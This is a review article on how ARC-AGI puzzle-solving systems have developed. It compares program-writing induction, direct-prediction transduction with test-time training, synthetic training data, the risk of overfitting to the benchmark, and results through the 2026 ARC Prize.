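In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data were existing ARC and ConceptARC tasks, including the demonstration pairs of the tasks under test, plus recoloured, rotated and reflected copies. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, but only 20% when Vakde trained it on each task separately, so more than half of its score depended on learning from other human-made tasks. Vakde argues that ARC should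 now ban synthetic data, and says that the training tasks already contain every concept the evaluation tasks need.

According to Chollet and colleagues, SOAR, a program-writing system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, fine-tunes a language model on the records of its own searches, so it needs neither a hand-made programming language nor a collection of solved tasks. Li and colleagues say that their own system, BARC, does not become more capable by solving new problems, and that they would find it more compelling if a system discovered for itself the knowledge they wrote into the seeds. SOAR partly addresses these limitations, but it also starts with a great deal of knowledge because it relies on a pretrained language model.

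Practice seems to matter more on harder puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scores 4% and Vakde's network 7%, while NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, scored 24.03%. Its developers, Sorokin and Puget, released 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered copies with it (*NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*). NVIDIA, their employer, explains that the competition's time limit ruled out heavy reasoning during the test, so the team used that reasoning beforehand to produce training puzzles. The final models then only had to recognise and adapt patterns.

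Training on synthetic ARC-like tasks is very close to what Chollet warned against in 2019. Yet NVARC was scored on tasks its developers had never seen. It failed on three-quarters of them, although at least two people had solved each one. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues trained on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks and reached 27.08% on the semi-private set. Training on this scale improves scores, but they were still not good by late 2025.

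### Overfitting to ARC as a whole

The ARC Prize organisers, including Chollet, did not treat BARC's synthetic data as disqualifying. *ARC Prize 2024* records that Li and colleagues won first prize for the year's best paper. A year later, though, Chollet and colleagues warned of a new kind of overfitting, in which a model can do well on hidden tasks if they are too similar to the public ones and it has trained on enough material of that kind. They believe this is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design.

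Chollet and colleagues' evidence is a piece of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC data. Its reasoning doesn't show how much that exposure helped, and they say they cannot measure the effect. Some developers do train on such puzzles. NVIDIA, for example, has published *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a collection for training language models to solve ARC tasks by writing Python.

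A private test set cannot prevent this kind of overfitting, because it only keeps the individual tasks secret. Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC's 1,000 tasks might overlap in their concepts and so be open to shortcuts. If Li and colleagues are right that about 100 seeds introduce nearly all the important concepts, the overlap is large.

### New tasks or new concepts?

Claiming generalization here means claiming either that a system can solve a new task that uses familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, or that it can handle a concept that is new to it.

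The first claim holds despite the objection. The reduced BARC solved 19 of 100 private tasks, and its networks helped a joint system, built with Akyürek and colleagues, reach 47.5% on another hidden set. Some of the hidden tasks may closely resemble a remix, but Li and colleagues did not use either hidden set to generate their tasks.

Even this kind of generalization is not automatic. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and used it to make 1,600 new tasks. The best open-weight language model they tested got 63.48% of the test grids right, but it got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. In some of the remaining tasks, the model may have found the right rule and occasionally misapplied it. Mondorf and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on tasks from their generator, and the better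 one reached only 17.59%, so access to a task generator evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, because none of these experiments kept a concept out of training and then tested for it. Ouellette's test tasks recombined known operations, and BARC's seeds came from training tasks that Chollet had designed to introduce the core knowledge ARC requires. BARC's scores therefore give little reason to expect the system to solve a puzzle whose central idea appears neither in the seeds nor in what its language models had already learned.

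## What does the success of each approach imply, and has the split lasted?

Li and colleagues found that program writing and direct prediction solve partly different tasks. Researchers disagree about what this means for building more general AI, partly because of claims in *ARC Prize 2024* that need correcting.

### The organisers' account of 2024

*ARC Prize 2024* credits that year's progress to three kinds of methods: language models that write programs or guide a search for them, transductive models with test-time training, and combinations of the two. It reports that the best submissions using only one approach scored around 40%, and concludes that "only an ensemble of both can compete" for the top score.

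The report also describes program search as deep recombination, meaning that it builds long combinations from a small set of general operations. It describes test-time training as drawing on a vast number of specialised skills stored in a network's weights and combining them only shallowly. In the blue-bar task, a program chains four general steps. A network might already have learned a routine for comparing two panels, which test-time training would only have to adjust to the new colours. This is an analogy, and the report does not measure how deeply either kind of system recombines its operations or skills.

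### Two claims that need correcting

Two transductive systems have scored above 11% without test-time training, contrary to the claim in *ARC Prize 2024* that none does. The transductive half of BARC's reduced competition entry scored 18% on the private set. On the report's own leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given just the puzzle as a prompt, scored 14% on the semi-private set with a single attempt.

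The broader point about adaptation is sound, however. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where it averaged 28.96% over four runs. It scored 10.42% when they removed both test-time training and its search for likely grids, and had another model choose among sampled answers.

The claim that only an ensemble can compete has weaker support. *ARC Prize 2024* counts the system built by the ARChitects, the winning team of Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, among those that combine induction and transduction. But the system writes no programs, and the paper also lists it as an example of test-time training. As Nguyen and Trinh describe it, the system uses a language model that writes grids as text and is trained again on each test task's demonstration pairs. A search then follows every partial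 grid whose probability stays above a threshold, and the system ranks the finished grids by how probable they remain when it rotates, reflects or recolours the puzzle.

That last step partly makes up for transduction's inability to check an answer against the demonstration pairs. An answer that looks right in only one orientation is probably a mistake. But a network can be wrong in every orientation, so the ranking is weaker evidence than correct outputs on the demonstration pairs would be.

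The main results of 2024 on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks look like this when sorted by what each system did:

| System | Approach | Score | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Transduction with test-time training | 55.5% | Private |
| Jeremy Berman | Language model writes and revises programs | 53.6% | Semi-private |
| ARChitects | Transduction with test-time training | 53.5% | Private |
| Akyürek and colleagues with BARC | Both | 47.5% | Semi-private |
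| Ryan Greenblatt | Language model writes and revises programs | 43% | Semi-private |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | Both | 40% | Private |
| alijs | Brute-force program search | 40% | Private |

The top three systems each used one approach. Barbadillo's combination did no better than alijs's program search, which used no language model. The semi-private entries could use about 1,000 times as much computing power as the private ones, so the table doesn't compare the two groups on equal terms, but it does show that a single approach could compete.

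### Half the tasks yielded to brute force

*ARC Prize 2024* also warns against reading much into scores of this size. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the private tasks, but together the teams solved 49%, all using some form of brute-force program search with no learned guidance about which programs were promising. The report concludes that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carries no useful signal about general intelligence.

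The report goes too far in treating 49% as a score that brute force could have achieved in 2020. The figure counts a task as solved if any team solved it, but a real ensemble would have had to pick two answers from all those the teams proposed. Still, alijs's single entry reached 40% by similar means four years later. A system that scores 55% on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore have solved mostly tasks that need no insight, whether it wrote programs or predicted grids.

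Small differences between scores mean even less. Four competitions used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers had reported around 10,000 scores on them to participants. Each score revealed a little about the tasks.

### Three readings

Chollet thinks deep learning should guide a search for programs, because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. With 100 operations available at each step, there are 100 million four-step programs and 10 quadrillion eight-step ones. If a network could narrow each choice to ten plausible operations, those numbers would fall to 10,000 and 100 million. The network would guide the search with guesses, but the resulting program would consist of exact steps that the solver can check.

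The evidence for this view in 2024 was thin. *ARC Prize 2024* concedes that program search with deep learning did not clearly beat brute force with similar computing power. It estimates that Greenblatt's method could reach 85%, but only by trying about 100 million programs per task. No one had tried the design Chollet favoured, in which a specialised network chooses each branch of the search. Ouellette's later program search comes close to that design, but he tested it only on small artificial tasks.

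Cole and Osman argue that deep learning is enough if the network keeps learning during the test. They think earlier networks failed because developers stopped training them before giving them new puzzles, and that a system should train as part of answering. The two highest scores on the private set support this view, since both came from transductive networks with test-time training. The main objection comes from Ouellette, whose experiments suggest that test-time training mostly brings out what the network has already learned. The strongest systems of this kind also depended on very large collections of practice puzzles.

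Li and colleagues think that neither approach is sufficient and that future systems should interweave them. Their controlled comparison is the best argument for this, but it supports an ensemble more directly than interweaving. BARC uses transduction only when induction has failed, so neither helps the other while it is working on a task. The advantage of combining them may also be temporary, since better test-time training let BARC's transductive network solve most of the tasks that its inductive model solved.

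*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* interweaves induction and transduction. When several programs fit the demonstration pairs but disagree about a test input, a language model selects the most plausible output, and the system discards the programs that don't produce it. In the miniature blue-bar task, the model would choose between the grids produced by the rules "neither pattern has maroon" and "the patterns match". This worked better than choosing a fitting program at random, but it can only help if one of the candidate programs is correct.

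### Do programs still help a strong predictor?

If Cole and Osman are right, programs should add little once a transductive system is good enough. If Li and colleagues are right, they should keep adding something. Three comparisons bear on this:

| Direct predictor | Without programs | With programs | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC's transductive network, with Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training | 53% | 61.9% | Public ARC-AGI-1 |
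| NVARC | 27.64% to 29.86% | 31.53% | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model | 49.86% | 54.03% | Public ARC-AGI-2 |

Akyürek and colleagues' own network scored 47.1%, and using BARC's models raised the score by almost 15 points. About six of those points came from replacing their grid predictor with BARC's. The other nine, or about 36 tasks, came from adding BARC's program writer.

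Case and Danger report the NVARC result in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, uses an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, to find the programs that describe a task's grids most compactly. It contains no neural network. Alone, it scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It scored 31.53% on the competition's live leaderboard when combined with NVARC.

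That leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, as Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues explain, so AlexNot's result should be compared with NVARC's score on those tasks rather than on the private set. Nguyen and Trinh give NVARC's semi-private score as 27.64% in 2025 and 29.72% for a later release, and their four runs ranged from 28.47% to 29.86%. AlexNot therefore seems to have added between two and four points, or about two to five of the 120 tasks. Scores for identical versions of NVARC and its variants typically vary by about two points between runs, so one combined result cannot establish a gain that small.

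Nguyen and Trinh achieved a similar improvement without any programs. They fine-tuned NVARC further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, and it averaged 31.72% over 22 runs. AlexNot, however, takes under five minutes of the competition's 12-hour limit to work through all 240 hidden tasks, so even a small real gain from it would be worth having.

The third comparison is the cleanest because the same model produced both kinds of answer in the same attempts. Nguyen and Trinh used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. After the model wrote its output grid, they prompted it to express the same transformation as a Python function, then ran that function on the demonstration pairs. In 98 of 344 attempts, the program fitted every pair. Putting those programs' outputs ahead of the model's own grids raised the score by about four points.

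The check was less reliable than it had been for BARC. Of the 98 fitting programs, 22 (22%) gave the wrong test output, compared with about 9% of BARC's on the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks. A fitting program was still much more likely to be correct than the average grid. Programs also took little text to write, only 4.5% of the total generated by a fine-tuned version of the model.

All three comparisons favour combining induction with transduction, but none tests whether transduction would do as well if it were combined with a second, different grid predictor. Ensembles often gain simply because their members make different mistakes. The results are evidence that programs remain useful, but they don't show that a direct predictor will always need them.

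ARC-AGI-2 also offers a rough test of the idea that models using test-time training recombine what they have learned only shallowly. Many of its puzzles need several rules that interact, or steps that build on one another. As the idea predicts, the best transductive score on private tasks fell from 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 to 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition. But program search did no better. Brute force had reached 40% on the older private tasks, while AlexNot scores 13.33% on the newer public ones. The test is inconclusive, because the organisers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, which biases the comparison against program search.

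### Reasoning models blur the distinction

By the end of 2025 the organisers were using different terms. Chollet and colleagues call the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve its solution to one task, the defining theme of that year. The solution can be a program or a network's weights, so the term covers both program search and test-time training. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) still defines induction and transduction in the familiar way, but it also stresses the growing importance of refinement, adaptation and search at test time.

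Reasoning models are harder to classify as inductive or transductive. Nguyen and Trinh report that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, measured Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. With its reasoning turned off, the model scored 1.5%. Its weights do not change during the test, and none of its 344 attempts on the public tasks contained Python until Nguyen and Trinh prompted for it. The model is therefore transductive by the definition used for BARC. Yet it can write tens of thousands of words proposing rules, testing them on the demonstration pairs and abandoning them, which looks much more like induction in English.

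Stating a rule does not by itself make this work. Nguyen and Trinh trained one version of the model partly on ready-made explanations of how puzzles work. It began 149 of its 172 attempts with a summary of the solution, and none of those 149 was correct. Overall, it solved nine test inputs, while a version trained only on the model's own successful reasoning solved 37. Nguyen and Trinh suspect that the explanations taught the model to state a rule without exploring, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

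These results support Cole and Osman's claim that a system must adapt to each puzzle, but not the stronger claim that its weights must change. Supporters of Chollet's view could call the reasoning a guided search for a program written in words. That is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, which relied on a computer being able to run each candidate program exactly.

### Programs in interactive games

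ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Direct prediction and program writing both have counterparts in these games. A model can choose each move from what it has seen so far, or it can write a program that simulates the game and use the simulation to plan its moves.

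Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took the second route. In their system, Schema, a language model writes each game's mechanism as a program and tests it against the recorded moves, much as BARC tests a program against demonstration pairs. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than people need when they first play the game. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model without Schema.

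The programs may not account for all 82 points, because Schema also changes how the model records its observations and revises its plans. A second run on games where the first scored below 80 also raised the published score, since the better result counted. Memory alone seems to matter a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the foundation's standard set-up and 100% with an adapter that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

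Later, stronger AI models can also do well with much less scaffolding. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026 with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That set-up lets a model carry forward notes of its choosing but does not supply Schema's method of modelling the game. Executable models of a game are still clearly a powerful tool for weaker AI models.

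### The 2026 competition

On 4 December 2026 the foundation released new results for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private tasks, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The best private score a year earlier had been 24.03%. All the winning systems run offline.

These scores do not show which approach won. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which covers both sides of the split, but does not say how any of the four ARC-AGI-2 systems produces its answers or what synthetic data it trained on. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives only the result. Tufa Labs also won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its earlier milestone entry there played the games by writing and running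 Python (ARC Prize, 2026), but the team may have used a different method on static puzzles.

The closest detailed evidence comes from Nguyen and Trinh, who worked under the same hardware limits and published in November. Their best system scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks using a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a tool for checking programs, so it drew on both approaches. The winners may have done something similar, but they led by nearly 35 points and could well have used a different method.

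Nguyen and Trinh's results are also a reason not to assume that the winners succeeded by training on more synthetic puzzles. They built 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules and checked that the examples in each task ruled out the most similar alternatives. NVARC scored 28.61% when fine-tuned on these tasks and real ones together, about three points below its average with real tasks alone. It had already trained on millions of mostly synthetic examples, so it may have had little left to learn from the extra ones. The new tasks also differed from real ARC puzzles in having larger grids and a colour key in every input.
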